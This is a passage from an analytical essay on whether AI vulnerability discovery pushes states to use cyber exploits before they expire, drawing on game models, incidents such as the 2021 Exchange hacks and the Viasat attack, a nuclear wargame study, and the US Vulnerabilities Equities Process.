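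The fourth mechanism is closest to premise five. Healey and Jervis argue that the short life of cyber capabilities may force a state to use them or lose them once it expects a conflict. In the game, retaliation lowers the payoff of going first by 7 because the state could otherwise have avoided it. If both states were certain of war, retaliation would come anyway, and the state would compare 10 for going first with 10P for waiting. Any decay would then favour going first.

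However, as the last section showed, rediscovery usually takes effect too slowly to matter in a crisis. Suppose a state has an exploit with an average life of half a year and faces a 0.5 chance of war. Holding the exploit for one more week is worth 4.8 and acting now is worth 3, so it would wait. The rival could make the exploit useless sooner by protecting itself. Healey and Jervis quote a report, co-written by former Pentagon official James Miller, which warns that combatants may strike early because they expect the other side to reduce its vulnerability. If emergency patching and disconnected networks would cut the exploit's chance of surviving the week to 50%, waiting would be worth 2.5, and the state would act. AI would add to the pressure to act in a crisis if it helped an alarmed rival search and repair its networks within days.

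Healey and Jervis worry that evidence of restraint in cyber conflict could encourage attacks. They discuss a survey by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider in which Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. Optimists can take the result as a sign that cyber conflict will stay separate from war, but Healey and Jervis argue that a rival could see it as a chance to attack with less risk of retaliation.

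Cyber operations meant to calm a crisis can also fail. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* criticises proposals to deter Russia with a dramatic cyberattack, such as disrupting the internet across the country. The article argues that this would raise the risk of escalation, particularly given Russia's declared policy on the first use of nuclear weapons.

Most of the evidence for pressure release dates from after the Cold War, when the major powers were avoiding every kind of armed attack on each other. Their restraint may be a weak guide to the effects of cyber weapons. For the same reason, there is no direct evidence for Healey and Jervis's own prediction about acute crises. They conclude only tentatively that cyber conflict tends to provoke more cyber conflict.

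### Why going first may gain little

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan make the main opposing case in a 2019 article that Healey and Jervis summarise. They consider cyber operations poor tools of escalation for four reasons. A capability may not be ready when a sudden crisis arrives, and its effects are uncertain and often limited. Using it has drawbacks, such as revealing a vulnerability that the rival can then close. The victim has few suitable ways to respond with conventional force.

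The uncertainty about effects is a strong argument against going first. Suppose the attack in the game works only 60% of the time. Healey and Jervis note that a failed attack may provoke much the same backlash as a success, so the expected gain is 6 and the cost is still 7. Acting now is worth −1, while waiting is worth 0.6 even at a P of 0.2, so the holder should let its exploit expire. At that P, acting pays only if the holder is at least 78% confident that the attack will work. Few planners would be that confident in an untested attack on a network they had never controlled.

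AI weakens some of the four reasons more than others. A state that can find a flaw in hours is more likely to have an exploit ready for a sudden crisis, and it loses less by using one that is about to expire. AI does less to remove uncertainty about an attack's effects, because the attacker still needs to know how the rival's systems are arranged. Healey and Jervis add that leaders who fear a major war will accept more uncertainty than they would in peacetime. *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, a later *Foreign Affairs* article by Borghard (now publishing as Erica Lonergan), argues that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it.

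A state in a hurry can also spy instead of attacking. For example, spying with a gain of 4 and a loss of 0.5 is worth 3.5, while an attack with a gain of 10 and a loss of 7 is worth only 3. Governments have long tolerated much of the spying they do on each other, so pressure to use capabilities early may usually lead to more theft of secrets and few attacks. But the victim may mistake spying for attack preparations, and more intrusions make that mistake more likely.

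### Access already in place

Before an exploit expires, a state can use it to plant hidden access in a rival's network and keep that access for a war. Patching the flaw does not by itself remove an intruder who is already inside. The state can still lose its access if the network's owner finds it, replaces the equipment or changes the settings.

In the game, holding an exploit with an average life of one year and a P of 0.37 is worth 1.85, while attacking now is worth 3, so its owner should attack now. If the owner can instead use the exploit to plant access that has an 80% chance of lasting until the conflict, waiting is worth 4, before counting the risk of planting it. A state can therefore use an exploit before it expires without doing any damage. This seems a more likely response to faster expiry than a wave of destructive attacks.

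However, planted access creates its own pressure to act early. *The Damoclean sword of offensive cyber*, an academic article on the policy problems of cyber weapons, points out that a planted tool cannot report whether it still works without risking exposure, so its owner finds out only by trying to use it. If a rival discovers one tool and starts a wider search, the owner may fear losing all of them and be tempted to use the rest. The article also calls cyber weapons a first-strike capability, in contrast to nuclear weapons, and suggests that their short life may encourage immediate use. Better detection by AI could bring this pressure back, because in the game, waiting with planted access is no longer the better choice once its chance of lasting falls below 60%.

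### What a first strike can disable

Schelling argues that a balance of forces is stable when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. Two gunfighters have a reason to shoot first only because a dead man cannot return fire. A cyberattack rarely destroys the other side's ability to retaliate. A state can store its exploits on offline computers and launch them from rented machines in other countries, so blacking out its cities does not remove the exploits.

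A first strike can still spoil some of the rival's capabilities. If both states hold the same flaw, the first to use it may expose it for both. The attacker may also disconnect and patch its own networks before it strikes, because it expects retaliation. The game assumed that a first strike would spoil half of the waiting state's capability. At a P of 0.9, if it spoiled less than a third, waiting would be better even if the rival were certain to strike first. Premise five therefore depends heavily on how much of the rival's capability a first strike spoils, which is probably well under half for most cyberattacks.

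The damage from a rival's attack gives a state an extra reason to go first only if going first would reduce that damage. Suppose the attack would do damage of 8 to the waiting state, in addition to spoiling half its capability. If going first would not reduce the damage, the state can tolerate a 67% chance that its rival will strike, as before. If going first would halve the damage, the tolerable chance falls to 24%.

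The pressure to strike first therefore depends heavily on the target. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) separates counterforce capabilities, aimed at military systems, from countervalue capabilities, aimed at vital assets such as power and water supplies. Schelling observed that a weapon that can hurt people but cannot damage the other side's forces gives its owner no reason to strike first. By the same reasoning, exploits against power grids should create little first-use pressure, however frightening they are. Exploits against air defences or military communications can create more. In 2007, Israeli aircraft reportedly entered Syria undetected because Syrian air defences were receiving a false picture of the sky. An exploit that does this is worth most at the start of a war.

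Smeets also suggests that a set of counterforce capabilities costs more to maintain, because a state needs different ones for different possible conflicts and has to renew them constantly. Faster expiry would therefore most affect counterforce capabilities, which have the strongest first-strike value. Many countervalue attacks would use exploits for industrial equipment, which are likely to last longer for the reasons given in the third section.

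A larger arsenal can make a first strike less attractive. Schelling gives an example in which each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. An attacker needs about 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to 100, but about 800 to reduce a force of 400 to 100. Likewise, a state can lose several exploits and still retaliate if its exploits target many unrelated products, but it cannot count on this if they all target the same component.

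The most serious exception is an attack on the systems that command nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay describe CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme from the Cold War that an East German intelligence officer uncovered. Its reported aims included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and sending false orders in computer-simulated voices. The Soviet Union would have recovered and changed its systems, so the United States would have had only one chance and needed to destroy the Soviet nuclear forces at the same time. Such a capability works only once, cannot be shown to the rival beforehand and could disarm that rival, so the pressure for first use would be strong even if the capability were unlikely to expire soon.

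### Disclosure as another way to act first

The game so far gives each state two choices, but a state can also report the flaw to the software's maker. Two formal models are closer to this situation. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us*, a 2010 position paper by Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, presents two games in which nations discover vulnerabilities. Each nation must either share what it finds with the maker, which protects its own computers, or keep it for an offensive advantage and leave those computers at risk. A nation that keeps a flaw therefore risks harm from a rival using the same flaw, which the single-holder model in the last section leaves out.

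*How Shall We Play a Game* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) assumes that states have automated tools for finding, exploiting and patching flaws. People still work out by hand how to use these tools in a conflict, which the paper observes slows everything down. Its model uses game theory to help with those decisions. *Game Theory*, an explanation of this kind of game by the security company ForAllSecure, lists four basic moves for a player that finds a flaw. The player can exploit it, disclose it, exploit it and then disclose it, or disclose it and then attack targets that have not yet applied the fix.

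A state can deprive a rival of a weapon without attacking, by disclosing the flaw it relies on. Suppose a state's exploit has a P of 0.2, so using it is worth 3 and holding it is worth 1. Suppose the rival would do damage worth 8 if it knew of the same flaw, and that using the exploit would not prevent this. If a fix would reach the state's own networks in time, disclosure is worth 8 times the chance that the rival knows of the flaw. Disclosure is then better than using the exploit when that chance is above 37.5%.

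AI searching makes an exploit expire sooner and also makes it more likely that a rival has found the same flaw. Faster rediscovery therefore lowers the value of waiting and raises the value of disclosure. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the state's own society runs the vulnerable software and how quickly it patches. A state has good reason to report a flaw in a browser its own citizens use. If the flaw is in equipment that only its rival uses, disclosure protects nobody at home, and the state again has to choose between using the exploit and holding it.

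## What holders have done when a capability was about to expire

Mathematical and game-theoretic models show what a holder could gain by using a capability early, but real holders rarely explain their timing. The useful cases are those where a holder had reason to expect to lose a capability and then changed its behaviour. The one good public example from espionage is the mass break-ins through Microsoft Exchange in 2021. Criminals tend to use an exploit quickly and widely whether or not a fix is coming. Politics or war explains the timing of the best-known destructive attacks by states at least as well as expiry does.

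### Exchange, early 2021

In December 2020 researchers at DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security company, found two flaws in Microsoft Exchange, the email software that many organisations run on their own servers. Together the flaws gave an outsider control of such a server. DEVCORE told Microsoft on 5 January 2021, according to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team. By then someone else was already using the flaws. The security firm Volexity saw attack traffic from 3 January, and DomainTools' *Examining Exchange Exploitation and its Lessons for Defenders* cites sources who put the first activity as early as November. If those sources are right, the attackers did not get the flaws from DEVCORE, and two parties found the same ten-year-old mistakes within weeks of each other, years before AI could have helped.

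According to reconstructions by Krebs on Security (2021) and Unit 42, the attackers chose their victims carefully for about eight weeks, and then the pace of the attacks changed within days.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February | Microsoft tells DEVCORE that it plans to release a patch on 9 March |
| 23 February | Microsoft reportedly sends partner companies code that demonstrates the attack |
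| 26–27 February | Targeted break-ins turn into worldwide scanning and mass break-ins |
| 27 February | Microsoft tells DEVCORE that the patch is almost ready |
| 28 February | Several more groups are using the flaws |
| 2 March | Microsoft releases the patch, a week early |
| 3 March | Attackers control tens of thousands of servers and take thousands more every hour |

An incident responder told SC Media that the attackers were very focused until 27 February and then began operating on a much larger scale. The new victims included schools, hospitals and regional hotel chains. Ryan Kalember of the email security firm Proofpoint told The Japan Times (2021) that the attackers behaved almost as though they knew their opportunity was about to end.

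The attackers may well have known that a patch was near. On 23 February, Microsoft notified partner companies in its Active Protections Program, which gives about 80 security firms early notice of flaws so that they can prepare defences. About ten of the firms are in China. BornCity's *Was there a leak at Microsoft in the Exchange mass hack?* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft was investigating whether a leak had played a part. Anyone who obtained the notice would have learned that Microsoft knew about the flaws and would soon patch them.

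It made sense for a holder with that knowledge to act quickly. A week after the patch came out, 100,000 of the world's 400,000 Exchange servers still lacked it, so a holder who waited until then would have lost about three quarters of its possible targets. Attacking thousands of servers at once normally ruins an exploit by drawing attention to it, but this one was about to lose most of its value anyway, so even targets such as a hotel chain were worth attacking.

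The Exchange attackers also made their access outlast the exploit. On many servers they installed a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder come back and give the server commands. The patch fixed the vulnerability but did not remove the web shells. Hundreds were still on American servers at the end of March, and in April the US Department of Justice announced an operation to remove them. This matches the last section's game, in which planting access was a better response to faster expiry than a destructive attack.

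The main rival explanation for the surge is that more groups got hold of the exploit. From 28 February the security company ESET saw five more spying groups using the flaws, and its *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021) reports signs of malicious activity on more than 5,000 servers. Unit 42 found six different passwords on web shells from those days, which also points to several groups. One password was "orange", perhaps a reference to Orange Tsai, the DEVCORE researcher who found the flaws. An ESET researcher told SecurityBrief Asia that some of the groups attacked before the patch came out, so they cannot have worked out the flaws from it. If a leak armed several new groups in late February, newcomers may account for most of the surge.

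Both explanations are probably partly true. The newcomers had the same reason to hurry, since a leak from Microsoft's partners would have told them that a fix was coming. The original holder also seems to have attacked widely. *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, an April 2026 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, quotes an FBI official who attributes more than 12,700 compromised American organisations to Hafnium, the group Microsoft first blamed.

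The same press release describes charges against Xu Zewei, a contractor who allegedly worked for China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors say Xu reported his successful break-ins to a ministry officer on 28 February 2021, in the middle of the surge. The officer allegedly told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer. If these allegations are true, the ministry was supervising the campaign while it grew. The press release gives no reason for the change in pace. China has called the accusation against it groundless.

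The Exchange case is therefore good evidence that spies hurry when they know a fix is coming. It is weaker evidence of how a holder would act knowing only that AI has raised the general risk of rediscovery, because the Exchange exploit had days left, whereas faster rediscovery usually shortens an exploit's life from years to months.

### SharePoint, July 2025

Four years later something similar happened to SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. A researcher demonstrated two flaws in it at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, as Risky Bulletin's *Three Chinese APTs are behind the recent SharePoint zero-day attacks* recounts. Microsoft notified its partner companies on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. It saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July and released its first patch the next day. According to Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in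 SharePoint hack* (2025), Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said the most likely explanation was that someone in the partner programme had used the notices to build the exploits.

The SharePoint attacks also look like a rush to beat a patch, but they fit the argument less well. The contest took place only two months earlier, so the attackers may not have held the flaws in reserve. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) identified two of the groups as Chinese state hackers, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and noted that Linen Typhoon had historically relied on existing exploits. If the exploits came from a leaked warning, they had an expected expiry date from the start. Attackers who used them as soon as they were ready would have acted the same way whether or not that date mattered to them.

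The mass attacks also came after the first patch. On 18 July, Eye Security saw large-scale exploitation and soon found dozens of compromised servers. Microsoft then released further updates for two flaws closely related to the original pair. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Says Chinese APTs Exploited ToolShell Zero-Days Weeks Before Patch* notes that it remained unclear which flaws the attackers had used and when. If they were already using the second pair in early July, the 8 July patch was not their deadline.

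The intruders again tried to secure access that would outlast the fix. They stole the servers' machine keys, the secret codes a server uses to check that data is genuine. Eye Security warned that thieves could use these keys to attack a server even after it was patched, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). From 18 July a third group, which Microsoft believes is based in China, used the flaws to install ransomware. Spies and extortionists had both used the flaw within about ten weeks of its entry in a contest.

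### A criminal exploit built with AI

Criminals have their own reasons to attack many targets quickly. In May 2026, Google's threat researchers reported the first confirmed zero-day exploit that criminals had built with AI. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source system administration tool. The researchers inferred that AI had been used because the code contained textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. The group had a record of mass attacks and planned another with this exploit.

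News reports of Google's findings differ on why the attack failed. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors probably got in the way. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* credits Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws, with discovering the flaw before the attack began. Both explanations could be true. If Big Sleep found the flaw without seeing the criminals' code, two AI systems found the same flaw at about the same time, as the first premise predicts.

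Neither report suggests that the criminals expected a fix. The group's stakes were probably about the same from year to year, and in Axelrod and Iliev's model that is reason enough to use an exploit at once. The group would probably have planned the same attack even if the exploit could have lasted ten years. AI matters more to such criminals because it supplies exploits than because it makes them expire sooner.

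### Stuxnet and the trouble with fitting cases

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Axelrod and Iliev infer that the low persistence of its four zero-days put pressure on the attackers to use it soon. The worm was also stealthy. It sped up some centrifuges in short bursts, stopped the control panel from showing the change and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high for the United States and Israel because delaying Iran's programme was worth far more before Iran could build a weapon than afterwards. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that their model would have the attackers use Stuxnet as soon as possible, as they apparently did.

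The high stakes alone would explain this timing. In the dice examples, a holder acts on the highest roll no matter how long its exploit will last, so the model predicts an attack at very high stakes even when the exploit is durable. There is no public information on how long the Stuxnet attackers thought their exploits would last, or whether they would have waited if they had expected them to last longer, so we can't tell whether expiry affected their decision.

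Another of Axelrod and Iliev's cases shows that attackers can hurry for other reasons. After Stuxnet became public, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco and affected 30,000 of its workstations. The company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested that the attackers had rushed it. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the rush to Iran's wish to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive, and they do not mention any exploit that was about to expire.

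Axelrod and Iliev also include a case that their model does not fit. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need, to pressure Japan over a detained fishing captain. China controlled 97% of world exports and could probably have kept that power for years, but using it prompted other countries to invest in their own production. For a capability with such high persistence and low stealth, the model recommends waiting for a graver dispute, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early. That is reasonable as advice to China, but if they treat a case that doesn't fit the model as the holder's mistake, the cases that do fit are only weak evidence that holders actually reason this way.

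### Viasat and the invasion of Ukraine

The clearest case of a state timing a cyberattack to a war is the one against KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. The attack also cut remote connections to wind turbines in Germany. The European Union, the United States and Britain blamed Russia.

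Viasat reported that the attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device, then sent the modems commands that overwrote part of their memory. By that account, the attack did not depend on a secret software flaw that someone was about to fix. The attackers still risked losing access, since Viasat could have corrected the configuration at any time, but they attacked on the day when disrupting Ukraine's communications was most useful to them.

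This fits the earlier example of a holder who saves a capability that is worth far more in a war than in an ordinary year. It also fits Healey and Jervis's point that fear of retaliation stops restraining a state once it expects to fight anyway. The public record does not show how long the attackers had access to the network before the invasion. They may have kept that access for months and risked losing it, or broken in shortly before, once the invasion date was set. Either way, they acted first because the war was starting, and there is no sign that they feared a Ukrainian cyberattack.

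### Perishable weapons that go unused

Smeets thinks perishability may help explain why states use cyberweapons so much less than tools for spying. This can be true even if perishability also encourages early use. A destructive attack is easy to detect, which gives the holder a reason to save its weapon, but the weapon is unlikely to stay usable for long, which gives the holder a reason to hurry.

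Faster rediscovery can also reduce the number of attacks by leaving holders without a working weapon when they want one. Suppose a cyber command needs a year to prepare a weapon for a particular target, and starts again whenever the weapon stops working. If a weapon lasts L years on average, the command has a working one for a fraction of the time equal to

L / (L + 1)

If a command needs a year to prepare a replacement after each weapon expires, it would have a working weapon 87% of the time with RAND's average life of 6.9 years, 50% with a life of one year and 33% with a life of half a year. In the last case, a crisis that came without warning would find the command without a working weapon two times out of three. Shorter lifespans could then mean more use in quiet years and less in crises. AI might partly restore readiness by shortening preparation. If preparation took three months, a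 command whose weapons lasted half a year would have a working one two thirds of the time.

*Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, describes past cyber operations as often messier and less successful than media coverage suggests. States may launch few destructive cyberattacks mainly because such attacks are hard to carry out and achieve too little, rather than because of how soon the capabilities expire. If so, the small number of attacks does not show whether expiry makes states more hasty or more cautious.

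### Known flaws and stolen passwords

State hackers can use stolen passwords as well as known exploits, which Smeets says mature agencies mainly use. In 2016 Rob Joyce, who then led the US National Security Agency's main hacking unit, said that states use zero-days less often than people think, and that stealing credentials was a more fruitful way into big corporate networks. Schneier on Security's *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* quotes these remarks sceptically, since the Shadow Brokers leak later that year showed that the agency did keep unreported flaws. But an agency can hold many zero-days and still use stolen passwords for most of its break-ins.

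Evidence about other states supports the same conclusion. Linen Typhoon, one of the SharePoint groups, had long used exploits that already existed. Axelrod and Iliev say Chinese industrial espionage persisted despite frequent discovery partly because targets had not installed patches for known flaws. About three quarters of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026 were first attacked after the flaws were published.

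The spread of AI vulnerability discovery gives attackers no reason to hurry to use stolen passwords or exploits for flaws that already have patches, because it does not shorten how long either remains useful.

### A wargame with an exploit of unknown lifespan

Real decisions about secret exploits are classified, so researchers have also studied the decisions people make in wargames. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. More than half the players were senior professionals, and about 71% were American. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and declares the region its own. In the second,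 it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

The teams differed only in what the researchers told them about cyber capabilities. Some were told that they had an exploit that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, some that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, some both, and some neither. In the instructions, the exploit had a high chance of success, but it was unclear how long it would exist.

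| What the team had | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | About half as often as above | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | None to use | None to use | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | None to use | None to use | 28% | 0% |

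Most teams with an exploit held it back in the first scenario and used it in the second. The threshold model predicts this, because the stakes had risen. Some teams said they were saving the exploit for later, even though they didn't know whether it would last, and others feared nuclear retaliation.

The study is less informative about expiry because every team with an exploit received the same vague statement about its lifespan. The results therefore cannot show whether teams would have used an exploit sooner if they expected it to expire sooner. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the exploit was especially hard to leave unused because exploits are time-sensitive, but they did not test this. A direct test would be to tell half the teams that the exploit should last ten years and the other half that it should last a month.

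On first-use pressure, the results partly contradict the fifth premise. Teams that knew of a weakness in their own nuclear command did not rush to use nuclear weapons, and many players said the weakness made them more cautious. Teams that doubted whether their weapons would launch were less confident in threatening to use them. In the first scenario, having a weakness also seems to have made teams more reluctant to use the exploit. In the second, teams with both an exploit and a weakness used the exploit slightly more often than teams with only an exploit, and some wrote that the weakness had pushed them to act. If the four groups were equal in size, this gap of ten percentage points is about three teams and could easily be due to chance.

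The players' confidence in the exploit was a larger danger than the prospect of losing it. Players most often said they used the exploit to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack, and many considered it less escalatory than other options. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about disabling the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 19 of them combined the cyberattack with attacks by other means, such as air strikes. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. In a real crisis, a government this confident in its exploit might strike early even if the exploit would keep working for years.

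The design probably made the exploit more attractive than a real one would be. Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave it an unusually large effect, which they think would be possible only against a highly centralised command system with little backup. A later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that centralised command can create an incentive for deliberate nuclear escalation. The teams also faced no live opponent and did not see consequences of their choices, such as the exploit failing or provoking retaliation.

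### Since the announcement of Mythos

Between Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 and early December, no public evidence emerged of a state using up its stored exploits before AI could find the flaws behind them. Evidence published by Google suggests that states are instead building up their supply, which would ease any pressure to use what they hold. SiliconANGLE reports that a North Korean group sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse flaws and test exploits. A group with suspected links to China tried to get Google's Gemini model to search router software for flaws.

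States could have used many stored exploits without the public noticing. If attackers can still use a zero-day for an average of 312 days before disclosure, as Bilge and Dumitras found, and the chance of disclosure is the same every day, an exploit first used in early April would have about a 54% chance of being public by early December. For exploits first used at a steady rate over those eight months, the average chance is about 30%. If a state had used 20 stored exploits in this way, about six would now be public, and they would be hard to notice among the roughly 90 zero-days that attackers use in a year. Investigators would still have to link the six to one state and show that it had used them because it expected to lose them.

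Other kinds of use would be harder to hide. The Exchange surge became worldwide news within about a week, and Saudi Aramco noticed its attackers promptly. If a state had used its stored exploits for mass break-ins or destructive attacks after April, someone would probably have noticed by now, although the attacker's identity and motive might still be in doubt. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that states have not begun a wave of destructive attacks to use their exploits before AI finds the vulnerabilities they rely on. It is weak evidence about spying, because an agency could have spent the year using its exploits to set up lasting access to foreign networks without anyone finding out.

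## How governments decide whether to keep or disclose a flaw

A government that holds a secret exploit can use it, let it expire, or report the flaw to the software's maker. In the United States, a board of ten agencies decides whether to keep or disclose a flaw, using a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision, such as a spy agency's wish to keep a way into foreign networks or the Treasury's wish to protect banks. The procedure affects the incentive to use exploits early partly because it governs how many flaws the government keeps. After a vote to disclose, the agency holding the exploit also knows roughly when it will stop working.

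### The American process, step by step

The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. That year Bloomberg News reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and revealed the process as evidence that the government leaned towards disclosing flaws. According to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, ODNI did not mention that agencies had failed to follow the process between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that the NSA had been the only agency reviewing its flaws, and that it had done so only internally.

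The current charter is the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). Its stated aim is to protect the public by disclosing flaws unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them. The process runs as follows:

1. *Trigger.* An agency must submit any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known if the software's maker already knows about it.
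2. *Submission.* The agency describes the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
3. *Notice.* The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies. They have five business days to reply that the flaw affects their work and whether they agree with the recommendation.
4. *Discussion.* Agencies that disagree have seven business days to settle the matter with the one that submitted the flaw.
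5. *Decision.* The Equities Review Board meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. It votes if it cannot reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
6. *Disclosure.* If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the maker, within seven business days where possible.
7. *Reassessment.* The board reconsiders a retained flaw every year until it discloses the flaw or the flaw becomes public. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting it, members have one business day to decide whether to disclose.

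The board's members come from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA and US Cyber Command, which do much of the government's hacking, take part through Defense.

An annex lists the questions the board should consider, without assigning them weights. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough owners would install a patch. The operational ones include what the exploit could achieve, whether the agency has another way to achieve it, and whether disclosure would reveal secret sources. The board also considers the government's relations with industry and other countries. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and used to work at Microsoft, told Zetter that no reliable formula exists. Even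 Microsoft finds it hard to learn how many hospitals or banks depend on its code inside someone else's product.

The board can also choose a middle course, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the exploit.

Zetter reports that flaws are exempt from the board's review if an agency buys them under a non-disclosure agreement or a foreign government shares them under a similar understanding. The agency must still tell the board's chair about each one, and the other members learn how many there are. A seller wants a non-disclosure agreement mainly when it hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption for bought flaws therefore covers the ones that other buyers are most likely to hold. It probably also covers some of the shortest-lived flaws, because bought exploits in RAND's data had a much shorter average life than the rest.

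### What the published numbers show

Since 2018, Congress has required a yearly public count of the flaws the government discloses. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* puts the total for fiscal year 2023 at 39. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years and then reconsidered. ODNI could not report how many of the 39 the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. When Zetter wrote in early 2025, the 2023 count was the only one that had been made public.

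The page omits the number of flaws the board kept. Officials have long claimed that the process discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that held for new submissions in 2023, the board reviewed about 32 and kept three. At that rate, it would take more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws the board released. Either the board used to keep more each year, or the officials' percentage also counts flaws that agencies had used for years and then gave up.

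The second possibility bears directly on early use. The NSA published a disclosure rate of 91% in 2015, and Reuters reported, citing current and former officials, that the agency often exploited a flaw before telling the maker. A high disclosure rate is consistent with that practice, since a flaw reported after six years of spying counts the same as one reported at once.

Critics have asked for more openness for years. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) concludes that the process lacks accountability, transparency and public trust. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 count, told Zetter that the public does not know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones. The disclosure rate could fall without a change in the law, because only the reporting requirement is set by law. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist now at Columbia University,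 told Zetter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep a flaw unless they have a reason to disclose it.

### What keeping EternalBlue cost

EternalBlue shows how keeping a flaw secret can go wrong. The exploit attacked a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. According to The Washington Post, the NSA used the exploit for more than five years, and some officials discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. The agency kept it secret because the exploit produced so much intelligence.

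In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and the group published the EternalBlue exploit in April. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. In June the NotPetya malware used the same exploit, among other methods, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

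Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the revised charter as a response to demands for openness after the leak. Gaudion's *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* treats WannaCry as one more reason to fix a process whose loopholes scholars and former officials had criticised since it began. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law-journal article, draws a lesson about how the government buys hacking tools as well as how it uses them.

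Earlier disclosure of the flaw used in WannaCry would have given owners more time to patch their computers. Defenders of retention correctly point out that Microsoft released its patch 59 days before the attack, so the victims were owners who had not installed it. If the number of unpatched computers halved every two months, about half would still have been exposed after 59 days, while a patch released one year earlier would have left fewer than 1% exposed. In practice, patching slows as only careless owners remain, so the benefit would have been smaller than this, but still large.

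The NSA lost EternalBlue through theft. An agency also loses the use of an exploit when a researcher finds and reports the flaw, but that makes everyone else safer, whereas a thief who publishes a working exploit gives it to criminals. The longer an agency keeps an exploit, the more chances a thief has to take it.

### Disclose nearly everything, or keep a working stock

Schneier argued in 2014 that the NSA should disclose almost every vulnerability it finds, because when one person finds a flaw, another often finds it soon after. He held this view even though he thought there were too many flaws for fixing any one of them to make much difference. Geer proposed that the US government corner the market by offering ten times what any other buyer would pay for flaws and publishing the ones it bought. If flaws are as sparse as he thought, this would empty rivals' stockpiles too.

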